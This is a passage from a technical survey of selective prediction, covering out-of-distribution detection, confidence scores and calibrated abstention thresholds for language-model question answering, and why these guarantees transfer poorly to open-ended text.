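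A symmetry argument explains why a few validators are enough. If K validators and the expert's true policy were all drawn at random from the same distribution, the true policy would disagree before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Goel, Pei and Wang use game theory to extend this to any true policy in the family. For a family of |Π| deterministic policies and n runs from each environment, the stopping rate and the extra cost both shrink roughly as √(log |Π|/n). The number of steps affects them only through the maximum cost of a run and the size of the family.

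If the expert sometimes acts at random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up small differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total is too large. Reaching an error of ε then requires at least on the order of 1/ε³ labelled runs, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies.

### How this differs from detecting unusual inputs

A common alternative is to reject inputs that look unlike the training data, judging by the network's confidence or its internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measure shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. A network learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with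 those of the cats. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

PQ learning tests whether the training data determine an input's label. Suppose each candidate classifier labels numbers above some threshold positive, and a test input lies far above every training example. A distance test would reject this input. Rejectron, the PQ learning algorithm, accepts it because every threshold that correctly labels a positive training example also labels this input positive. Rejectron can also reject inputs that look ordinary individually if many of them fall where classifiers that fit the training data disagree.

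The guarantee depends on knowing a suitable family C. It doesn't cover the dogs, because every rule that chooses among aeroplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies them. It is also of little use for large neural networks, because Rejectron, like the earlier strategies based on agreement, would reject almost everything with them, even without a shift.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method for detecting such shifts. Detectron trains new networks to agree with the original network on the training data and disagree with it on the test inputs, while checking that they stay accurate on fresh data from the training distribution. It then repeats this with unseen inputs from the training distribution in place of the test inputs. If disagreement is much easier to produce on the test inputs, Detectron reports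 a harmful shift. It outperformed earlier shift detectors with as few as ten test inputs, but its warning applies to the whole set, so the designer still has to decide which inputs to reject.

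## Selective answering by language models on questions with checkable answers

The reject option is easy to apply to a language model that answers questions, provided someone can mark each answer right or wrong. The model is the predictor f, and the threshold on the confidence score is outside the model, so the owner can change coverage without retraining. Risk-coverage curves and guaranteed thresholds work as before. The confidence score is harder to define, because the model generates an answer rather than giving a probability for each label on a short list.

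### From marked passages to generated answers

Early systems were still similar to classifiers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, used a model that answers a question by selecting a span of text from a given passage, so a softmax still gives every possible answer a probability. They trained the model on the SQuAD dataset and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. The largest probability was a poor score for deciding when to answer because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

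Their remedy was a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five largest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from a third dataset, used as a substitute for the unfamiliar questions. At 80% accuracy on the answered questions, the classifier let the model answer 56% of the questions, compared with 48% using the largest probability and 75% using a perfect ranking. Training the classifier on SQuAD alone gave 54%, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing unfamiliar questions. Averaging the model's probability over 30 dropout runs did slightly better than either version of the classifier, at 57%.

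In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared confidence scores across language tasks and proposed an extra training penalty that improved the scores with little added computation.

For models that write their answers, four kinds of score are common:

- Answer likelihood is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it is the probability of the chosen option.
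- Agreement among samples requires generating several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups answers with the same meaning and is low when most fall into one group.
- A self-check presents the model with its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score, called P(True), compares the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False".
- A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Training it takes graded answers.

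### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy ranked the answers of Llama 3.2 3B better than a correctness probe did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. For Qwen3 4B, the probe did better, with 0.89 against 0.84. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so entropy couldn't separate them.

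Such ties limit how low selective risk can go. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those 400 are wrong. An entropy threshold must accept all 400 or none of them. If the other 600 answers have a higher error rate, selective risk can't fall below 15% unless the system answers nothing. The probe gives the tied answers different scores, so it can separate some of the wrong ones from the right ones.

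Phillips and colleagues combined an entropy score with the probe in a logistic regression. The combination usually improved the risk-coverage curve and brought the error rate closer to its target. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy scores alone couldn't bring selective risk below 15% at useful coverage, but the combined scores could. The clearest exception was on the hardest dataset, a set of medical exam questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system meet its targets.

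### Training the model to abstain

Another approach is to train the model to reply "I don't know". This is hard to compare with using an external threshold because the two methods usually answer different shares of the questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The researchers therefore adjusted the external threshold to match each trained model's coverage before comparing selective risk.

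At equal coverage, a trained model can do better by giving more right answers or by choosing better which questions to decline. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate without abstention. Zhang and colleagues split selective risk at coverage φ as

risk = r₀/φ − A − ((1 − φ)/φ) · D,

where A is the net number of answers corrected by training, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

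Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an external threshold withholds 400 answers, 300 of them wrong. The remaining 600 answers include 100 errors, a risk of 16.7%. A trained model that declines equally well but also corrects 30 answers has 70 errors, a risk of 11.7%. D is 75% for both systems, so the difference in risk comes entirely from A, which is 5% for the trained model.

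Results were similar for TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, D was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy with the original model. But TruthRL's A averaged 5.1%, while an external threshold has an A of zero because it leaves the answers unchanged.

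Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and added an external threshold. The table gives average selective risk at the coverage of each model trained to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to output "I don't know" when a question is beyond its knowledge. UCPO uses reinforcement learning and adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

| Trained method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
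|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The small advantage over TruthRL depends on one model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the accuracy-trained system's risk was 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but 0.3 points higher on average on the other two models. The stronger argument for an external threshold is that moving it can give any coverage, whereas retraining TruthRL with the different rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Accuracy training sometimes made the model's confidence signals worse, especially for Llama, so the designer should refit the probe afterwards.

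Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the approaches on Qwen3-14B using Chow's costs, written as rewards. The reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold t. They tested t = 0.65 and t = 0.85 on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompts for the models trained by reinforcement learning included the threshold. The table pools results from both thresholds.

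| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model with a calibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original model with a trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions. It reads a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. At t = 0.65 the selector and the self-check had almost the same coverage (41% and 40%), but the selector's selective risk was lower (16.2% against 23.0%), so it ranked the answers better. At t = 0.85 the self-check released only two answers, while the selector released 21% of answers, of which 11.3% were wrong. A logistic regression on the self-check score, trained with the same 8,000 labels, brought no improvement.

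Differences among the four reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive, with three training runs each. One difficulty is that the training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, changing the threshold t changes every reward by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. The runs also used only 504 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a selector would beat a larger training run.

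A model can also decide whether to answer before it writes anything, which saves computation if it then passes the question to a stronger model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that training models to make this decision can damage the ability they are supposed to assess. Models fine-tuned on the bare labels "solve" and "delegate" kept an average of only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of it. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the decisions learned through reinforcement learning scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the 0.78 for agreement among five generated answers.

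In mathematics, however, the label "solve" meant that at least one of five attempts was right. A model that is right on 20% of its attempts would get that label 67% of the time. A "solve" decision therefore isn't evidence that a single answer will probably be right.

### Calibrating a threshold on 1,000 graded questions

Even with a better score, the system still needs a threshold that meets its owner's error target. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply the fixed-grid method described earlier. They divide δ equally among the thresholds and, from those that pass, choose the one with the highest coverage.

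Suppose the owner has 1,000 graded questions, a 10% target, δ = 0.05 and five thresholds, so each bound may fail with probability 0.01. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding bound | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
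| 0.6 | 700 | 63 | 9.0% | 14.7% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 96 | 12.0% | 17.4% | 14.9% |

Someone who looked only at the observed error would choose a threshold of 0.6. The binomial bound certifies a threshold of 0.7, which lowers coverage from 70% to 60%, and the Hoeffding bound certifies none. With the binomial bound, there is at least a 95% probability that the procedure either chooses a threshold whose true selective risk is at most 10% or finds no threshold.

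Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on 100 random splits of each dataset, using semantic entropy as the score. With a 10% error target and the binomial bound, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% of TriviaQA questions with a 9.1% error rate. At a 5% target, its coverage fell to 39%. Vicuna-7B, which gets 41% of CommonsenseQA questions wrong, had no certified threshold for the 10% target in 66 of the 100 splits.

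But the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. The program tries every calibration score as a threshold and gives each test the full δ. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, which must stop at the first failure, but their program continues and keeps the last threshold that passes.

Even a valid certificate guarantees little about the cases where a threshold is found, because finding no threshold also counts as a success. At a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 splits, and the average test error in those splits was 5.5%.

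Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, avoid the large safety margin by giving up the guarantee for finite samples. In the example, their rule requires the number of wrong answers plus about 0.9 to be at most 10% of the answers given, at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. It would choose a threshold of 0.6, where 63 of 700 answers are wrong, because 63.9 is below 70. If the true error rate at that threshold were 11%, a sample with 63 or fewer errors would still occur about one time in twenty.

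With a target error rate of 15%, Lin and Dong's rule answered 46% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with an error rate of 14.3%. It answered 59% of those in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with an error rate of 13.8%. Coverage was 6 to 7 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound. The binomial bound might have achieved much of that gain, since it often raised coverage by several points over Hoeffding in Dong and Shinnou's experiments.

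*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to the rule on which Lin and Dong build. Choosing the highest-coverage threshold that satisfies the condition on the sample can miss the target even on average. The paper's alternative starts from a threshold known to be safe and extends coverage by a limited amount. If the threshold of 0.8 in the example had a true error rate of 5%, the formula would let the system accept at most 27 more of the 1,000 calibration answers, raising coverage from 50% to about 53%. The designer must show on separate data that the starting threshold is safe, and the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples.

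### A threshold for each group

A guarantee on the error rate across all questions can hold even when the error rate on difficult questions is high. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for groups of questions. The method first applies the threshold for a question's own group. If the question fails, the method applies the threshold for a wider group, which the designer calibrates only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. The aim is to keep the error rate at every level below 10% with 95% probability.

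On ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, the groups were three levels of difficulty. Over 500 random splits, a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. The grouped method never exceeded the limit, but it reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

The 11% is more likely to come from noise in the test half, or from the method testing 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them, than from the loose bound that Salem and colleagues blame. A loose bound would make violations rarer. The grouped method divides δ among the groups but not among the thresholds, so its proof has the same gap as the one for SGR.

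Most of the grouped method's safety came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched the grouped method's. For Qwen, the worst group then exceeded 10% in 1% of trials with either method. The grouped method's practical advantage is that it finds this coverage automatically.

### When the questions change

Separate thresholds help when the mix of known groups changes. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, the single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with Qwen. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's scores instead, the figure was 31%. A simpler method, with one threshold per difficulty level and no wider groups, exceeded the limit in at most 2% of trials under either definition.

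Other changes require new calibration data. With a new prompt for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's error rate at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam collection, Llama answered only 29% of ARC questions and the other two models answered none. Calibrating on 25 ARC questions could not certify any threshold, because certifying a 10% error limit at δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 answers without an error. With 500 questions, Llama's coverage returned to 70%.

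Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without recalibrating it. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its scores were miscalibrated. At a threshold of t = 0.85, only 66% of the released answers were right. The average reward over both thresholds was slightly negative, so a system that never answered would have done better.

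The certified error rate also depends on how answers are graded. In a deliberately mixed sample of 150 responses, Terven and colleagues found 40 right answers that exact matching had marked wrong, and no wrong answers that it had marked right. Such strict grading mainly lowers coverage. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage under a single threshold fell from 85% to 57%. Lenient grading is more dangerous because the true error rate can exceed the certified one. Dong and Shinnou, for example, marked a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6, so a wrong answer with similar wording could pass.

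## Why the theory transfers poorly to open-ended text

Trivia and exam questions have short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. Many requests to a language model ask for something longer, such as a summary, an explanation or a biography. These requests break six assumptions of the classical theory:

- The possible answers form a fixed list of labels.
- The model's probability for an answer estimates its chance of being right.
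- An answer is entirely right or entirely wrong.
- Someone can reliably tell which.
- Future inputs are independent draws from the population that supplied the calibration examples.
- The cost of a rejection, relative to an error, is known and is the same for every input.

Chow's rule applies to open-ended text better than this list suggests, because it requires only the probability that a reply is acceptable. It is difficult to define "acceptable", estimate that probability, and keep the estimate valid once people use the system.

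### Strings and meanings

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. But several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model has these probabilities when someone asks for the capital of France:

| String | Probability | Meaning |
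|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.30 | Paris |
| "It is Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "Paris, France" | 0.15 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |

With an answer threshold of t = 0.6, a system that treats each string as a separate label rejects the question, because no string has a probability above 0.30. It also can't choose between "Paris" and "Lyon", which have the same probability. Adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning gives Paris 0.70, so the system should answer.

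Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automate this step. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A second language model judges entailment with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. If P(C) is the total probability of the strings in cluster C, the semantic entropy is

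−Σ P(C) ln P(C).

In the example, the entropy is 1.35 over strings and 0.61 over meanings. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace P(C). Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, versus 0.69 for entropy over strings. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

The results on short questions showed that semantic entropy can't detect an error that every sample repeats. It can also raise false alarms, because the clusters depend on what counts as the same meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and flagged the answer as doubtful, although the two dates agree.

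Another limitation is that semantic entropy has a single value for each question, regardless of which answer the system gives. In the example it is 0.61 whether the system outputs "Paris" or "Lyon". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* and instead count how many of ten further samples match the answer the system would give. "Paris" would have about seven matches and "Lyon" about three.

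Clustering by meaning doesn't help when a question has many right answers. If someone asks for any European capital, a model might name ten capitals equally often. Each meaning has a probability of only 0.1, so the system rejects the question even though every answer is right. For grading, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest treating two answers as a match if they are equally correct. A confidence score could use the same test, but that would require knowing which answers are correct, which the score was supposed to estimate.

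### Likely strings and right answers

Even the 0.70 for Paris measures only how often the model produces that meaning. Chow's rule requires the probability that the answer is right, which can differ from that frequency for several reasons.

One problem is that longer replies have lower probabilities, even when they are just as accurate. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a string of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.60 and a string of 50 has a probability of 0.08. The usual correction averages the log-probability over the tokens, though Farquhar and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a doubtful detail. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the fiftieth, a year, has a probability of 0.2, the average corresponds to 0.92 per token, compared with 0.95 if the year had been certain.

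Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured the effect of answer length with Google's Gemini Pro, under a 10% limit on joint error. Questions in one dataset, Temporal Sequences, are about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where witnesses saw them. The model often answered with several sentences of reasoning. With the largest calibration set, a threshold on log-probability rejected 22% of these questions, while thresholds on the number of matching samples rejected 11% to 12%. On TriviaQA, where the answers are short, the scores performed about equally well.

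Training also makes the two probabilities differ. A model is first trained to predict text, which rewards it for matching how often people write something, whether or not it is true. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, rewards replies that people or automatic graders prefer. That reward does not specifically push the model's probabilities to match any frequency. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that language models are overconfident and that post-training makes this worse, though those findings may not apply to current models.

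### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

A defender of the classical theory could reply that Chow's rule still applies. Let A(x, y) be 1 if y is an acceptable reply to the prompt x and 0 if it isn't. Once the model has produced a reply, the only question left is whether that reply is acceptable. By Chow's rule, the system should release the reply when its probability p of being acceptable exceeds 1 − c.

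Neither the number of possible replies nor the probability of the string matters here. The rewards that Terven and colleagues used on short questions lead to the same rule. The ranking regret defined by Rabanser and Papernot also carries over. A risk-coverage curve can mean the same thing for essays as for handwritten digits.

This argument is right about the decision rule. String probabilities and semantic entropy can be used to estimate p, or a designer can instead learn p from graded replies, as the selectors and correctness probes in the previous section do. But the argument takes the function A as given and allows only two actions, releasing the whole reply or withholding it. A threshold tuned on past prompts still depends on future prompts being similar.

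### Replies that are partly right

Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The biography has a 0.60 probability of containing no errors, so a system with t = 0.8 withholds it. Withholding it discards an average of 9.5 true claims to avoid 0.5 false ones. With twenty claims, the probability of no errors falls to 0.36.

The obvious remedy is to judge each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 claims from biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. They didn't resample the sentences themselves because a new version might describe the person's family instead of their profession, and that change of subject would have counted as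 uncertainty. Scoring claims this way detected false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed claim filtering, which removes doubtful claims from a reply and adds a guarantee about those that remain. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the calibration. For each calibration reply, the designer finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. The designer then uses the rank formula of conformal prediction to pick one of these thresholds. With 99 replies and α = 10%, it is the 90th lowest. When this threshold is applied to the reply to a new prompt from the same population, all the remaining claims are true with probability at least 90%.

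A reply with no claims left counts as true, so this guarantee has the same weakness as a limit on joint error. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often replies kept any claims and whether they still contained enough information to answer the question. They tested biographies, mathematics problems and search queries, and gave the models reference material for each prompt. Filtering can't add facts that the model left out, and at strict targets it often left replies that were empty or of little use.

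Deleting a claim can also make later claims meaningless, as in a proof. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing among complete replies. The system samples 20 replies to a prompt, and another model scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. A reply's score is the product of its claim scores. The system discards replies below a threshold, then draws at random from the remaining ones and an explicit refusal. The refusal starts with 10% of the total weight, so the system refuses 10% of the time if all 20 replies pass, 31% of the time if five pass, and always if none pass.

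With Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, claim filtering produced many incomplete solutions once the target for error-free replies reached 60%, and the new method produced far fewer. On biographies, excluding refusals, quality fell less with the new method as the target rose. But claim filtering scored higher when the average included refusals, because the language model judging quality rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal.

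### Who decides what is right

Defining A is easy for a trivia question but hard for a paragraph. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked three automatic graders by hand on 100 question-answer pairs from each dataset. The F1 grader penalises missing and extra words relative to the reference answer, while the recall grader penalises only missing ones. The third grader uses Gemini to judge how similar the two texts are.

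| Grader | Mistakes on TriviaQA | Mistakes on Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 45 |
| Recall | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 |

The best grader for short answers was therefore not the best for long ones.

Grading mistakes can also change which confidence score seems best. Suppose half of 100 replies are short and half are long, and 80% of each kind are right. A score that ranks short replies first is useless, with an AUROC of 0.50. If the grader wrongly fails half of the right long replies, the same score gets an AUROC of 0.71 and could beat an informative score. This kind of mistake can also inflate the AUROC of log-probability, which falls with length.

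Entailment gives a more flexible test than word overlap. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines a reply as correct if the reference answer follows from it. If the reference is "Thomas Andrew Felton", this test accepts "Tom Felton", which exact matching rejects. But the paper also counts "2008" as correct when the reference release date is December 25, 2008, although the full date doesn't follow from the year. The test still leaves room for judgement, as clustering did in the BSkyB example.

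A small hand-checked sample can correct a cheap grader, because

true error rate = share graded wrong + share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed.

If a grader fails 12% of replies, and the sample indicates that it wrongly passes 2% and wrongly fails 3% of all replies, the true error rate is about 11%. Lee and colleagues replace each term with a cautious bound. They need human labels only to estimate the grader's mistakes. To estimate how often it fails replies, they can use thousands of others that have a reference answer but no human label.

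Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a simpler bound that leaves out the last term. On Temporal Sequences, they allow 5 percentage points for wrong answers that the grader passes. With a 10% limit on graded errors, the true joint error could therefore be as high as 15%.

### When prompts or settings change

A chatbot user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question until the system answers, so the questions aren't independent draws from a fixed population. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting a wrong answer past the threshold, the chance that at least one of five attempts does so is 67%.

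In a conversation, each reply also influences the next prompt. Even if errors are independent and 5% of replies are wrong, 40% of conversations with ten replies contain an error. A designer could get a guarantee for conversations by calibrating on whole conversations, but would then have far fewer examples, as with the LiDAR recordings described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee for claim filtering also failed under distribution shift.

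The distribution can change even if the prompts stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied temperature and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory), two settings that operators often adjust after calibration. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Halving the temperature squares them and rescales the results to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a threshold of t = 0.6, the system would now answer a question it used to reject, although the model has had no further training.

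The experiments used conformal prediction sets with eight small language models. On MMLU-Pro, the models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5, and the sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings, but only 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% at worst, when it used other settings. For some other combinations of models and datasets, changing the calibration settings had little effect or the sets were too cautious.

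These were label sets for multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't apply to rejection in free text. But the same change of scale would affect a threshold on string probabilities, and temperature also affects how often samples agree. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting the operator might use and choosing the most cautious threshold. For a system that can reject, this would lower coverage, and it wouldn't protect against settings the designer didn't anticipate.

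### Costs that differ between requests

A general-purpose assistant may receive one question about a film's release date and another about the dose of a drug. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each correctly. If declining to answer is 20% as bad as a wrong answer for the film and 2% as bad for the drug, the assistant needs at least an 80% chance of being right to answer the film question and a 98% chance to answer the drug question. It should therefore answer only the film question.

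When costs vary, the system needs a calibrated score and must also know the cost for each request. Users could state their threshold in the prompt, though a model may not follow it. For longer replies, even a single user may find it hard to name a cost. A casual reader may find a biography with a wrong birth year more useful than a refusal, while an obituary writer may find it much worse. Emmenegger and colleagues similarly conclude that the value of a refusal, compared with a riskier but partly informative reply, depends on where the system is used.

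### What the guarantees certify

Several of these methods have formal guarantees, but all of them depend on the calibration prompts resembling future ones and on the grader that labelled the calibration replies.

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Selective generation (Lee and colleagues) | Share of released replies that fail the entailment test | With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples |
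| Conformal abstention (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues) | Share of all questions that get a wrong answer | On average over calibration samples |
| Conformal language modeling (Quach and colleagues) | Share of prompts for which a set of replies contains no acceptable one | With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples |
| Claim filtering (Mohri and Hashimoto) | Share of prompts whose filtered reply contains a false claim | On average over calibration samples |
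| Posterior sampling (Emmenegger and colleagues) | Average loss, where a refusal has a loss of 0 | On average over calibration samples |

Selective generation comes closest to the classical goal because it limits selective risk. If the algorithm can't reach the target, it reports the lowest bound it could find, so the owner has to check that number before relying on the system. Lee and colleagues tested it on questions people had typed into Google, with a 25% target and δ = 0.02. GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the questions with an error rate of 15.9%, and Alpaca-7B answered 32% with an error rate of 6.9%. When answers were graded by exact matching, the algorithm couldn't certify the target for either model. The version that uses only human labels is a direct modification of SGR, so the gap in SGR's proof probably affects it too.

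Conformal abstention limits joint error, the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, can therefore exceed the target. On Temporal Sequences, with log-probability as the score, the joint error was 8.4%, but about 10.8% of the answers given were wrong.

In conformal language modeling, the system keeps sampling replies, drops those that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when the set seems good enough. Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test to calibrate the thresholds for these three decisions so that the set is likely to contain at least one acceptable reply. The user still has to work out which reply that is. In their illustration, a model drafts three reports on a chest X-ray. The first two describe findings that aren't in the image, but the set satisfies the guarantee because the third is acceptable.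 A radiologist could choose the right draft, but a patient probably couldn't. The method can also pick out individual phrases that are likely to be correct on their own, with a separate guarantee.

The finite-sample guarantee for posterior sampling covers a system that draws from a fixed number of sampled replies and the refusal. If the system instead draws from the model's full distribution, the error limit holds only as the number of calibration replies per prompt grows. Refusals count as error-free. When the system did not refuse, its replies on biographies were slightly less likely to be entirely true than the non-empty replies from claim filtering.

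## Telling a language model the threshold

When the harm from an error varies between requests, a user could write the threshold into the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A model that followed the stated threshold would be applying Chow's rule. Some large models abstain more as the stated threshold rises, but in small open models, the wording that offers the option to abstain has affected behavior far more than the threshold's value.

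### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing always beats abstaining. In Chow's terms, a rejection is penalized as much as an error, and the answer threshold t is 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

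A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but its selective risk was 79%, compared with 57% for GPT-5-mini. When both models were prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%).

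Models would still need to abstain even with better training data, because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's the way it can learn spelling from examples. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result covers models before post-training. Post-training could teach them to abstain, but a developer who selects models by accuracy has a reason not to teach this.

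### Two ways to state the same threshold

The 2025 paper would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t.

The 2026 version mostly uses a reward for abstaining, with scores of 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the threshold is still t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty form. Subtracting each score from 1 gives costs of 0 for a right answer, 1 − t for abstaining and 1 for an error, which are Chow's costs with c = 1 − t.

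| Threshold t | Rejection cost c | Penalty form: right, abstain, wrong | Reward form: right, abstain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1, 0, −3 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1, 0, −9 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

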